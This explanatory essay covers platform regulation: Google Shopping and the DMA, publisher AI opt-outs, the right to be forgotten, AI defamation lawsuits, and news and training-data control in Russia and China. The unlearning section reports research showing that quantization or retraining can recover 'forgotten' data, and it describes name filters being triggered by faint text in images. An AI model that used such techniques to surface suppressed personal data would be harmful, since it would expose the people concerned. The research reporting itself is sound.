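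After failing to negotiate a settlement, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. It found that in 13 countries Google had displayed its own comparison results at the top of the page while its ranking software, including the Panda update, demoted rival comparison sites. Google did not apply those demotions to its own service. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. Google appealed twice and finally lost on 10 September 2024, when the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024).

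### When favouring your own service is illegal

Self-preferencing means that a platform ranks its own services above those of rivals. EU law does not generally forbid this, as Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping* explains. A small supermarket, for example, can put its own biscuits at eye level. But a dominant company must not use its power in one market to distort competition in another. The Commission argued that Google dominated general search, that comparison sites depended on it for visitors they could not easily get elsewhere, and that Google had used this dependence to help its own comparison service. The law firm Hammarskiöld points out that the abuse was the combination of promoting that service and demoting its rivals.

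Google replied that its changes served users. Someone searching for running shoes probably wants to see shoes and prices, and a link to a comparison site only leads to another page of search results. Google also argued that it had no duty to let rivals into its shopping box. EU law makes a company share something it has built only if a strict test is met, but the courts held that the test did not apply because rivals already had access to Google's results and were complaining about unequal treatment within them.

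The American and European decisions differ partly because the FTC asked whether the shopping box improved search, while the Commission asked whether rivals had a fair chance to provide that improvement. A box can save shoppers time even if a rival could have filled it with better offers. The browser-extension experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed how many clicks a prominent position brings, but we can't infer from it which service deserved that position.

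### Did the remedy help rivals?

The Commission ordered Google to treat rivals equally and let the company decide how. Google set up its shopping service as a separate unit that bids against other comparison services for places in the shopping box. A Google spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the arrangement had generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services.

Rivals objected that those clicks usually take shoppers straight to a shop. The comparison service that placed the advertisement works more like an advertising agency, and few people visit its own site. Rivals also doubted that an auction could be equal when Google both runs it and bids in it. Suppose a click is worth €1 to whichever service wins it, and the winning bid is 80 cents. A rival keeps 20 cents. If Google's unit wins, it also keeps 20 cents, but the 80 cents goes to its parent company, so the group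 keeps the full euro. Google answered that the unit had to make a profit on its own, under the same conditions as everyone else. Even if it did, the group could afford to let it bid more than a rival could.

The number of clicks therefore doesn't settle whether the remedy restored competition. Comparison sites took the dispute to national courts and sued for damages. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the German site Idealo about €465 million, and Google said it would appeal.

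### From a court case to a standing rule

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law passed in 2022, turned the theory behind the Shopping case into a rule that applies in advance. The Commission designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers", which must not rank their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Their ranking conditions must also be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Commission no longer has to prove in each case that a gatekeeper abused a dominant position.

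Google had to comply from 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened an inquiry 18 days later. A year after the rule took effect, Google maintained that its original measures were sufficient and reported no further changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026). The Commission found that Google still favoured its own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. It fined Google €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026). The legal maximum is 10%. The order to change the results page probably matters more to Google than the fine, since further delay could cost it up to 5% of turnover in periodic penalties.

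Google changed its European search results on 8 September 2026. Rival services such as Booking.com can now appear before Google's own (Mehta, 2026, *Google Search is being forced to change*). A Google official told Reuters that this was the "largest reduction in quality of service" in the search engine's history (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*). But every figure behind that claim came from Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*). Some searches may well take longer now. Google has better data on this than anyone else, but it also has an obvious reason to describe a remedy it opposed as harmful. An independent experiment that randomly showed Europeans the old or the new page would be more convincing than Google's own figures.

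The July decision included no finding about AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to them, and the European Commission promised further talks in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

### A spam rule under investigation

In the Shopping case, Google exempted its own service from demotions that hurt rivals. A later EU inquiry concerns demotions under Google's spam policy on site reputation abuse, but no Google service obviously gains from these. In November 2024, Google withdrew an exception to this policy for publishers that supervised their outside partners' pages. News publishers complained that their ordinary sponsored sections and product reviews were losing search visitors.

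The Commission opened proceedings on 13 November 2025 to assess whether Google was giving publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to search, according to CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*. Google called the inquiry misguided, but Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported in May that the company had offered to change its spam policy. On 30 August 2026, Google dropped manual actions for searches made in the European Economic Area, where it may now rank the affected pages separately instead.

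Suppose a newspaper's coupon page would score 30 by itself, the newspaper's reputation adds 50, and a specialist coupon site scores 60. The newspaper's page ranks higher, with 80. Outside Europe, a manual action can push it far down the results. In Europe, it may lose only the added 50, which would still put it below the specialist. But a coupon page that scored 70 by itself would beat the specialist in Europe and could still be far down the results elsewhere. Separating the page's score from the newspaper's reputation therefore seems the better rule, because it removes the advantage of that reputation without penalizing a useful page.

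A Commission spokesman welcomed the change as the "repeal" of a policy that had unfairly penalised publishers, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) called the change an adjustment to enforcement and warned that regulators could stop the company from fighting real manipulation. The content strategist Lars Lofgren, cited in PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026), argued that the Commission was protecting big publishers' spam revenue and ignoring thousands of small sites that Google's software changes had ruined.

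The Commission said it would monitor the new policy, and neither side announced an end to the proceedings. As of December 2026, the proceedings appear to remain open, with no finding against Google and no fine.

### Publishers who left and came back

Comparison sites wanted more space on Google's pages. Newspapers wanted Google to pay for using their articles or stop using them, but they also wanted to keep the readers Google sent them. In 2006 Copiepresse, which represented French- and German-language newspapers in Belgium, sued Google for showing their headlines and extracts in Google News and keeping copies of their articles. A Brussels court ordered Google to remove the material, and an appeal court agreed in 2011. Google then removed the newspapers from its main search results, arguing that the order covered those results too. The newspapers called this retaliation. Google restored them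 within days, after Copiepresse agreed not to claim penalties for including them in search results, and the two sides settled in 2012.

In 2014, the German publisher Axel Springer withheld permission for Google to show extracts from some of its sites. It reported that its traffic from Google search fell by 40% and from Google News by 80%, and it gave up after about two weeks. The same year, Spain passed a law that gave publishers a right to payment for extracts that they could not waive, and Google responded by closing Google News there in December. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil later estimated that the closure reduced daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8% to 14%, with smaller sites losing more. Google News returned in 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate individually.

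Australia's bargaining code of 2021 tried instead to make refusing to deal expensive for the platform. If the government designated a platform and talks with a publisher failed, each side would submit a final offer and an arbitrator would choose one of them. This gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers. If the arbitrator thinks $5 million is fair and Google offers $2 million, a publisher that asks for $10 million loses because Google's offer is closer, while one that asks for $7 million wins.

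Google threatened to withdraw search from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week. Both then signed deals with publishers, and the government never designated either company. The threat of arbitration raised money for publishers, but it worked only while the platforms wanted to carry news. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals.

### Why a site may be afraid to refuse AI answers

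A publisher can use robots.txt to block the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data. It can also use Google-Extended to keep its pages out of training for Google's Gemini models and out of retrieval for AI products outside search. But AI Overviews draw on Google's ordinary search index, so until 2026 a publisher that wanted to stay out of them had to give up the text preview under its ordinary results or leave the index. Axel Springer's experience suggests how much losing the preview could hurt a publisher.

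Even a free choice to leave can be a bad deal for one publisher alone. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same story and 1,000 people search for it. Without an AI answer, 150 click an ordinary result, or 15 per newspaper. With an AI answer, only 80 do, and another 10 click a link in the answer, so each newspaper gets 9 visitors. (The shares of 15% and 8% come from the Pew analysis that Aral and colleagues cite.)

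| Who opts out | Visitors to a newspaper that opts out | Visitors to a newspaper that stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 9 |
| One newspaper | 8 | About 9 |
| All ten newspapers | 15 | – |

If one of ten newspapers opts out, Google can still write its answer from the other nine, so the newspaper loses its link and gains nothing. All ten would do better if they opted out together. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, because the answer would be worse without that story, at least until others repeat it.

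In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition inquiry into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, officials were concerned that publishers could not refuse this use, and the inquiry also covers Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI. The inquiry does not appear to have led to a decision yet.

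### What Britain required

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted sooner. On 3 June 2026, its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) ordered Google to let publishers withhold pages from both AI training and retrieval, which the CMA calls grounding. Publishers can withhold a whole site, a section or a single page, and Google must not lower or alter their ordinary search results in response. Google must also credit publishers clearly in its AI answers and give them figures on how users engage with their content there. Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google is testing the control with some British sites and plans to offer it worldwide.

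Many publishers wanted separate controls for training and retrieval. Google objected that publishers could then free-ride, keeping their traffic by allowing retrieval while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. This objection has some merit, but a publisher that allows retrieval still supplies current reporting, and Google benefits from that too. The CMA did not require separate controls, mainly because it saw no evidence that publishers needed them and thought more controls within search could become confusing.

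The requirement also does not make Google remove content that a model has already learned from, or stop it from using copies that appear in open datasets. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for them to leave in practice, and called for faster work on payment terms. The CMA promised to monitor what publishers are paid and to take further measures if necessary. In effect, Britain has given publishers the right to refuse and is waiting to see whether it improves their bargaining position, whereas Australia addressed bargaining first.

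### Which sources a model loses

Publishers who opt out differ systematically from the rest of the web. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. The share ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. A GEO vendor or the Pravda network, by contrast, wants AI models to read everything it publishes.

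In the town whose tap water contained lead, suppose the local newspaper has written four of the ten pages on the subject, the council two, and companies that sell water filters four. If the newspaper opts out of Google's AI, the sellers' share of the available pages rises from 40% to 67% without their publishing anything new. If it opts out just before the town replaces its pipes, a model already trained on the 2024 articles retains the information about the lead, but the newspaper's report on the new pipes is excluded from both training and retrieval. The council's pages could still report the replacement, but readers would lose the main independent source.

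An AI company can license the missing articles, which helps accuracy but could also affect recommendations. If a model has the full text of one magazine's headphone tests and only fragments of its competitors', it will probably rely more on that magazine, even if the contract doesn't cover recommendations. The magazine may also earn a commission on the headphones it praises. The AI company could reduce the problem by keeping the staff who negotiate licences out of decisions about how the model selects sources, and by telling users when an answer relies on a paid partner.

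The Google Shopping question, whether a company may favor its own products, arises again with AI models. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI search features. The EU's ranking rule applies to designated services, and the 2023 list did not include the Gemini app.

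Proving a breach would be harder for a written answer than for a shopping box. Suppose Gemini names Google Maps first in 80% of answers about navigation apps. That could reflect the app's fame, given the effect of brand names that Chen and Koudas found. A tester could put the same questions to models from companies that don't sell maps. If those models name Google Maps first in 78% of answers, Google has probably done nothing unusual. If they do so in 50%, investigators would have to look for an explanation in Gemini's instructions and in how Google graded answers in post-training. In the Shopping case, investigators had similar evidence, because Google applied different rules to itself and to its rivals.

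### How long equal treatment takes

| Dispute | Start | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | Foundem's complaint, November 2009 | Fine, June 2017 | 7 years 7 months |
| Google Shopping, with appeals | Foundem's complaint, November 2009 | Final judgment, September 2024 | 14 years 10 months |
| Copiepresse | Lawsuit, 2006 | Settlement, December 2012 | About 6 years |
| DMA ranking rule | Inquiry, March 2024 | Fine, July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
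| Site reputation abuse | Inquiry, November 2025 | Google's change, August 2026 | 9 months |
| UK publisher requirement | Google's designation, October 2025 | Order, June 2026 | 8 months |

The recent cases were much quicker, largely because regulators could apply a law written for such platforms and Google expected further penalties if it delayed. Appeals could still lengthen them. Even eight months is long compared with the time between AI model releases. Anthropic released a successor to Claude Fable 5 in less than three months, so a regulator may finish examining a model after most users have moved to another.

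A late ruling can still bring damages and set a rule for other companies, but it may not save the business that complained. The Raffs closed Foundem in 2016, the year before the Commission fined Google.

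## The right to be forgotten and false statements about people

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* published notices naming Mario Costeja González in connection with a forced sale of property to recover social security debts. The newspaper later put them online. In 2009 he asked it to take them down because he had resolved the matter years earlier. The newspaper refused because it considered the publication legally justified, according to *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, a case summary from the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid. He then asked Google to remove the links. Spain's data protection authority sided with him against Google but not against the newspaper, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

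On 13 May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a search company is responsible for how it handles personal data on other people's pages. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014), a person who wants a link removed asks the company first and can go to the authorities if it refuses. The company must remove the link if the information is inadequate, no longer relevant or excessive, even if it is true and was published lawfully. In the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the test, a person's privacy normally outweighs both the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for that person's name. Privacy may not prevail if, for example, the person has a role in public life.

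Delisting removes a page only from the results of searches for the person's name. The page stays online, and other searches still find it. In July 2014 Google told the BBC that it had removed a 2007 blog post by the journalist Robert Peston from some results. The post criticised Stan O'Neal, a former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, and many people assumed that O'Neal was hiding his record. But a search for O'Neal still found the post, because the request had come from someone who had commented on it.

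### Who asks Google, and who succeeds

*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), written entirely by Google employees, describes how the company handled these requests. Between May 2014 and May 2019, 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist 3,231,694 pages. It delisted 44.5% of them, or about 1.4 million. Staff reviewed every request by hand. The median decision took 85 days in the first two months and six days after January 2017.

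From 2016, Google delisted 77% of the pages in requests from minors, 47% in requests from private individuals and 13% in requests from politicians and officials. It never delisted pages for companies. It delisted just over half of the directory and social media pages in the requests, compared with 35% of news pages and 19% of government pages. These differences are roughly what one would expect from the court's test.

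The thousand most active requesters, mostly law firms and reputation agencies, accounted for 16.3% of the requested pages and 23.4% of the delisted ones. Their success rate was about 64%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Professionals may pick stronger cases, but they would also avoid most of the mistakes, such as incomplete web addresses, that caused about a quarter of requests to fail after 2016.

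Google and the French regulator, CNIL, also disagreed about where delistings should apply. In 2015 CNIL told Google to apply them worldwide. Google objected that other governments could then demand the same power over what Europeans see. In September 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not require worldwide removal, so an employer searching in New York may still find a page that has been delisted in Madrid. Google must delist across the EU and seriously discourage people there from getting around the delisting, though a national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

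### Should a company decide?

The privacy argument for delisting is that search engines made old records easier to find. Only a determined researcher would once have found a notice about a small debt in a newspaper archive. Now a search engine shows it to any landlord or employer who searches the person's name, for as long as the page exists. Delisting restores some of the old obscurity without altering the archive.

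Press freedom groups reply that few people will read an article that doesn't appear in a search for the name of the person it concerns. The article may be true, and its importance may become clear only later, for instance if a former fraudster starts taking investors' money. Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman convicted of benefit fraud who sent Google documents that appeared to show he had been acquitted, and Google delisted 150 pages. He later asked it to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. Reviewers then rechecked the earlier documents, found that they were forgeries and restored all the pages, which they might never have done without his second request.

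Google's procedure handles about 47,000 pages a month for free, which no court could do. Google also refuses some requests, so it does not simply approve everything to avoid trouble. The procedure's weakness is that only the person making the request can appeal to a regulator. A newspaper has no equivalent right when its article is delisted, and may not know that a request exists. In 2020 Sweden's regulator ordered Google to stop telling site owners about delistings, because the message could reveal who had asked. Outsiders can't check the decisions, since publishing them would defeat their purpose. The arrangement seems acceptable for home addresses and old photographs. For news articles, regulators could at least examine a random sample of approvals, as well as the refusals that people bring to them.

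Pages that make false statements about a person raise a different problem, because the public has little interest in finding them. In December 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a search company must delist such a page if the person supplies evidence that an important part of it is manifestly inaccurate. The person does not have to win a case against the publisher first.

### When there is no link to delete

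Suppose the newspaper in the town with lead in its water wrongly blamed an engineer in 2024, and Google has since delisted the articles for searches of his name. A model that learned from them in pretraining can still repeat the accusation, because its weights contain no link to delete. The model may also generate an accusation against him that nobody ever wrote. In 2023 ChatGPT produced the false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the answer, but he did not sue, according to a round-up of such disputes by the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026).

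A company can respond with an output filter, which blocks certain words before the user sees them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write "David Mayer". It did the same for Hood and for Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and unblocked it. A filter works immediately and stops the exact name almost completely, but it also blocks true statements and everyone else with the same name, while a description such as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" may get past it. People can also use a filter to disrupt someone else's conversation. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that faint text reading "David Mayer" in a picture was enough to halt one.

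Retraining without the offending articles is the most complete way to remove what a model learned from them, provided the company finds every copy and quotation, but it is far too expensive to do for one person. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in *Machine Unlearning* (2021): divide the data into, for example, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one model. But each model sees less data and may perform worse, and developers of large language models normally train one model on everything. They can more easily apply deletion requests when they clean the data for the next model. Deletion would not have helped Hood, though, because the false answer did not come from a page accusing him. Deleting true articles about a little-known person could even make the model more likely to guess.

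Unlearning methods try to remove a fact by adjusting the finished model. A simple version adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

(prediction error on text to keep) − λ × (prediction error on text to forget)

The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at predicting the text it should forget, and λ sets the weight of that reward. If λ is too high, the model loses unrelated knowledge, and if it is too low, the model retains the accusation against the engineer.

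Tests from 2024 suggest that these methods often hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its earlier accuracy on the other facts, which should not have happened if they had been erased. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to protect their other abilities showed 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding undid many of the changes. Newer methods may do better, and users of a chat service can't retrain the model or round its weights,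 though anyone who downloads an open model can.

Retrieval offers a quicker correction if the model finds the newspaper's apology. The company can also leave out a delisted page whenever a user asks about the person by name. But the model may repeat the accusation when search is off or finds nothing. Retrieval can also introduce new errors, as several of the lawsuits below allege.

### What European privacy law asks of a model

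The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase it when it is wrong. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person.

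The second complaint, which noyb filed with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. ChatGPT had given Arve Hjalmar Holmen a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The account included his real home town and the correct number of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer. noyb argued that the model might still contain the false information, and that a warning about possible mistakes does not excuse a company from the duty of accuracy. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by December 2026.

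noyb's claim about the inside of the model depends partly on whether weights count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that they don't, because they record statistical relations between pieces of words rather than facts about identifiable people. On that view, Holmen has rights over ChatGPT's output about him but not over the model's weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a stricter position in a December 2024 opinion. It held that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They must assess for each model how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data by questioning it, using any means reasonably likely to be used. The model is anonymous only if both risks are insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully,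 regulators can impose measures up to ordering the model's deletion.

The Board's test makes the research on unlearning legally important. A name filter makes it less likely that a question will elicit the data, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from extracting it. If rounding a model's weights can reverse an unlearning method, using that method would be weak evidence that an open model no longer contains the data. The Board's opinion guides regulators but did not decide whether any particular model passes the test.

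### Suing over an invented accusation

The United States has no general right to be forgotten, so people there have sued for defamation. A plaintiff must normally show that the defendant was at fault in publishing a false and damaging statement to someone else. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what others write. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-host discuss why Section 230 does not cover text that a company's own AI generates.

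| Case | What the AI answer falsely stated, according to the plaintiff | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host had embezzled from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025; no appeal reported |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Going ahead since July 2026 |
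| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general had sued a solar company | In Minnesota state court; no ruling on the merits reported |
| Keene v. Google | An author was serving a life sentence | Partly going ahead; amended complaint filed in October 2026 |

Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation against Walters, which Riehl did not believe. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any harm. Yam News found no report of an appeal as of 15 November 2026.

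Robby Starbuck's first suit produced no ruling, because Meta settled and hired him to advise on political bias in its AI. His second, against Google, lists 22 statements by the company's AI from August to October 2025, including that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that they are true. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this early stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could conceivably succeed, so she accepted, for now, output the AI generated for Starbuck that it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about him. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to such a count, so the figure may well be invented too.

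Starbuck's stronger evidence is that he had complained. A plaintiff has to trace actual malice to particular people at the company, and nobody at Google reads an answer before the user does. A warning from the person the answer describes is the obvious way for someone there to learn of the problem. He says he alerted Google publicly in 2023 and wrote to its lawyers twice in the summer of 2025, before all 22 statements. Walters had no comparable evidence that OpenAI knew.

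Wolf River Electric may have the best case because it appears not to be a public figure, in which case it would not need to prove actual malice. It can also point to lost customers, including one who cancelled a $150,000 contract, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, but no court has tested these figures. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline.

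In June 2026 a Munich court went further than any of the American courts. Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishing companies to fraudulent schemes, and Google left the text up after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter (ASIS International, 2026). The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims or face fines of up to $285,000, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The order is a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

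Judges in Munich rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI answers blindly, Connor reported for DW. In January 2026, Google made a similar argument to a federal judge in Illinois, saying its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking an AI Overview as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Warnings did help OpenAI against Walters, but Riehl had other reasons to doubt the answer. Wolf River's customers apparently believed what they read. A company that promotes its answers as useful will also have difficulty arguing that nobody should believe them.

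If courts settle on a duty to act after a complaint, they will have to decide what the company must correct. Google can delist a particular page, but a model that invents crimes can stop repeating one and produce another. James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired a television series, alleges that AI Overviews kept making false claims about him until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a disputed answer that attributed his supposed life sentence to Wikipedia, which he says contained no such claim. Wolf River says the same of the pages Google cited about it, and the Munich court also found that the sources in its case did not support the text. Google could check each accusation against the cited page before displaying it, without changing the model's weights. If the page does make the accusation,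 the person would still have to seek a correction or a delisting.

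## State control of news rankings in Russia and of training data in China

A company that is liable for false statements can check each one or stop using sources it has no time to check. Russia used this choice to gain control of the country's most widely seen headlines. They appeared on the homepage of Yandex, a Russian company whose search engine had about 45% of the national market in 2020. Above the search box, Yandex displayed the top five stories from Yandex.News, a service that grouped articles from thousands of sites and ranked them automatically. About 20 million people a day visited the homepage in 2017 (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021, *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation*).

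### Why Yandex dropped independent news

Officials first asked for control directly. After Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, they asked Yandex to show only articles from approved sources on its homepage and to give them access to the page "in the event of war". In *Toxic assets*, an investigation for Meduza (Reiter, 2022), Lev Gershenzon, who then ran Yandex.News, said the company's leaders talked their way out of it.

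In June 2016 Russia's parliament passed a law on news aggregators by 319 votes to none. It made any aggregator with more than a million daily users responsible for the accuracy of important public information, unless the aggregator had copied it word for word from a media outlet registered in Russia (Richter, *New Aggregators restricted in picking news*, 2016). The fine for a company's first offence was 600,000 roubles, then about $9,200 (The Moscow Times, *Russia State Duma Passes Law Regulating News Aggregators*, 2016). Lawmakers added the exemption for registered media as a compromise after aggregators called the original bill an impossible burden (The Moscow Times, *How a New Law Is Making It Difficult for Russia's News Aggregators*, 2017).

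Some invented figures show why the exemption for registered outlets mattered. Suppose an article from an unregistered site earns Yandex 5 roubles in advertising and has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a 600,000-rouble fine. The expected fine is 60 roubles, so Yandex loses money on average by showing the article. It would break even if the chance were one in 120,000. An article from a registered outlet earns the same 5 roubles with no risk of a fine, even if it is false. Yandex therefore has a reason to drop every unregistered site, however accurate, and the government doesn't have to ban any of them.

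Tatiana Isaeva, who ran Yandex.News by then, reached the same conclusion before the vote. She wrote that nobody could check the tens of thousands of incoming items, so aggregators needed to stop working with unlicensed media (Meduza's *Yandex considers refusing to aggregate news reports from unlicensed media* (2016)). When the law took effect in January 2017, the BBC's Russian service, Meduza and the independent site Mediazona disappeared from the headlines. That March, large anti-corruption protests hardly appeared on Yandex's main news page. Yandex denied tampering with its software and said the law had left it with far fewer sources.

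### A shorter list than the law required

The law doesn't explain why so few outlets appeared in the headlines. Russia had 81,220 registered media organisations in October 2016, according to Global Voices' *Russian Search Engine Will Only List Top News Stories from State-Registered Media* (2016). But when Daucé and Loveluck automatically collected Yandex's five headlines from June to December 2020, they found only 14 outlets, although Yandex's database listed 7,107 sources.

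Former employees told Reiter that Yandex had agreed on a list of 15 outlets with the presidential administration. Officials had wanted three to five. Yandex chose from the 50 most-cited outlets and included some that officials simply liked. It left out the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* and the radio station Ekho Moskvy, though both were registered and widely cited. Such informal government pressure on a company is called jawboning.

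Yandex responded to questions about the list by saying that an algorithm picked the headlines from registered media. Most of Reiter's sources were anonymous, but the audit predates their account and is consistent with it. A narrow selection alone would not prove political control, since an earlier study found that five organisations supplied nearly half of Google News's recommendations. It is much harder to explain why a ranking open to thousands of outlets would include only fourteen in seven months.

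Audits of Yandex's ordinary search results are less consistent. In September 2021 a Moscow court ordered Google and Yandex to stop showing results for "Smart Voting", a tactical voting project run by the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022), in *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, collected the top ten results on both engines around the election. Neither engine blocked the search. Google kept linking to the Navalny team's pages, while Yandex did so only once and returned more pages against the project than for it.

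Yet *Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?* (2023) found that state media supplied 7.74% of first-page results on Google and 3.73% on Yandex for trending searches in Russia, probably because Google ranks news outlets of every kind higher than Yandex does. Yandex's search engine could promote state media less than Google does and still hide more of an opponent's pages, because these are separate kinds of bias.

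### The invasion and the sale to VK

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later, when Vladimir Putin put the country's nuclear forces on alert, one of the five headlines on Yandex's homepage came from the state news agency TASS and referred to them only as "deterrent forces". On 1 March Gershenzon wrote publicly that the homepage was showing at least 30 million Russians that there was no war. Yandex.News had 8.9 million visitors a day in January and 14 million in March, so the restrictions affected more people after the invasion began.

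DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) compared Yandex with other search engines. Yandex ranked common Russian disinformation higher and anti-war material lower than the others did, and it omitted sites that the government had restricted.

Yandex employees asked their managers to take the headlines down. According to people at the meeting, the chief executive, Yelena Bunina, answered that this would bring ten minutes of glory, and then Yandex would be gone and nothing else would have changed. Managers feared nationalisation, and officials could also punish the company through its taxi and delivery businesses.

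In April Yandex announced it would sell Yandex.News to VK, a social media company run by the son of a senior Kremlin official. The final deal also gave VK the yandex.ru homepage, and Yandex received a food delivery service in return (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Reaches Binding Deal to Divest News Service, Homepage to VK* (2022)). Yandex said the talks had begun in late 2021, before the invasion, but sources close to both companies told Reiter otherwise.

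### What China requires of AI companies

China also makes companies responsible for content, and its rules for AI begin with the training data. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

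A technical standard sets out how to do the assessment. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a website or other source, a company must check a sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not use the source. The category covers political offences as well as discrimination, privacy violations and copyright infringement.

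If a foreign newspaper has 1,000 articles online and a checker considers 60 of them (6%) harmful to China's image, the company must leave out the other 940 too, including the football reports. If the checker considered only 40 harmful, the company could filter those out and use the rest. As with Yandex, the rule gives the company a reason to avoid a whole source because of some of what it publishes.

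The standard also describes these tests:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
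| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

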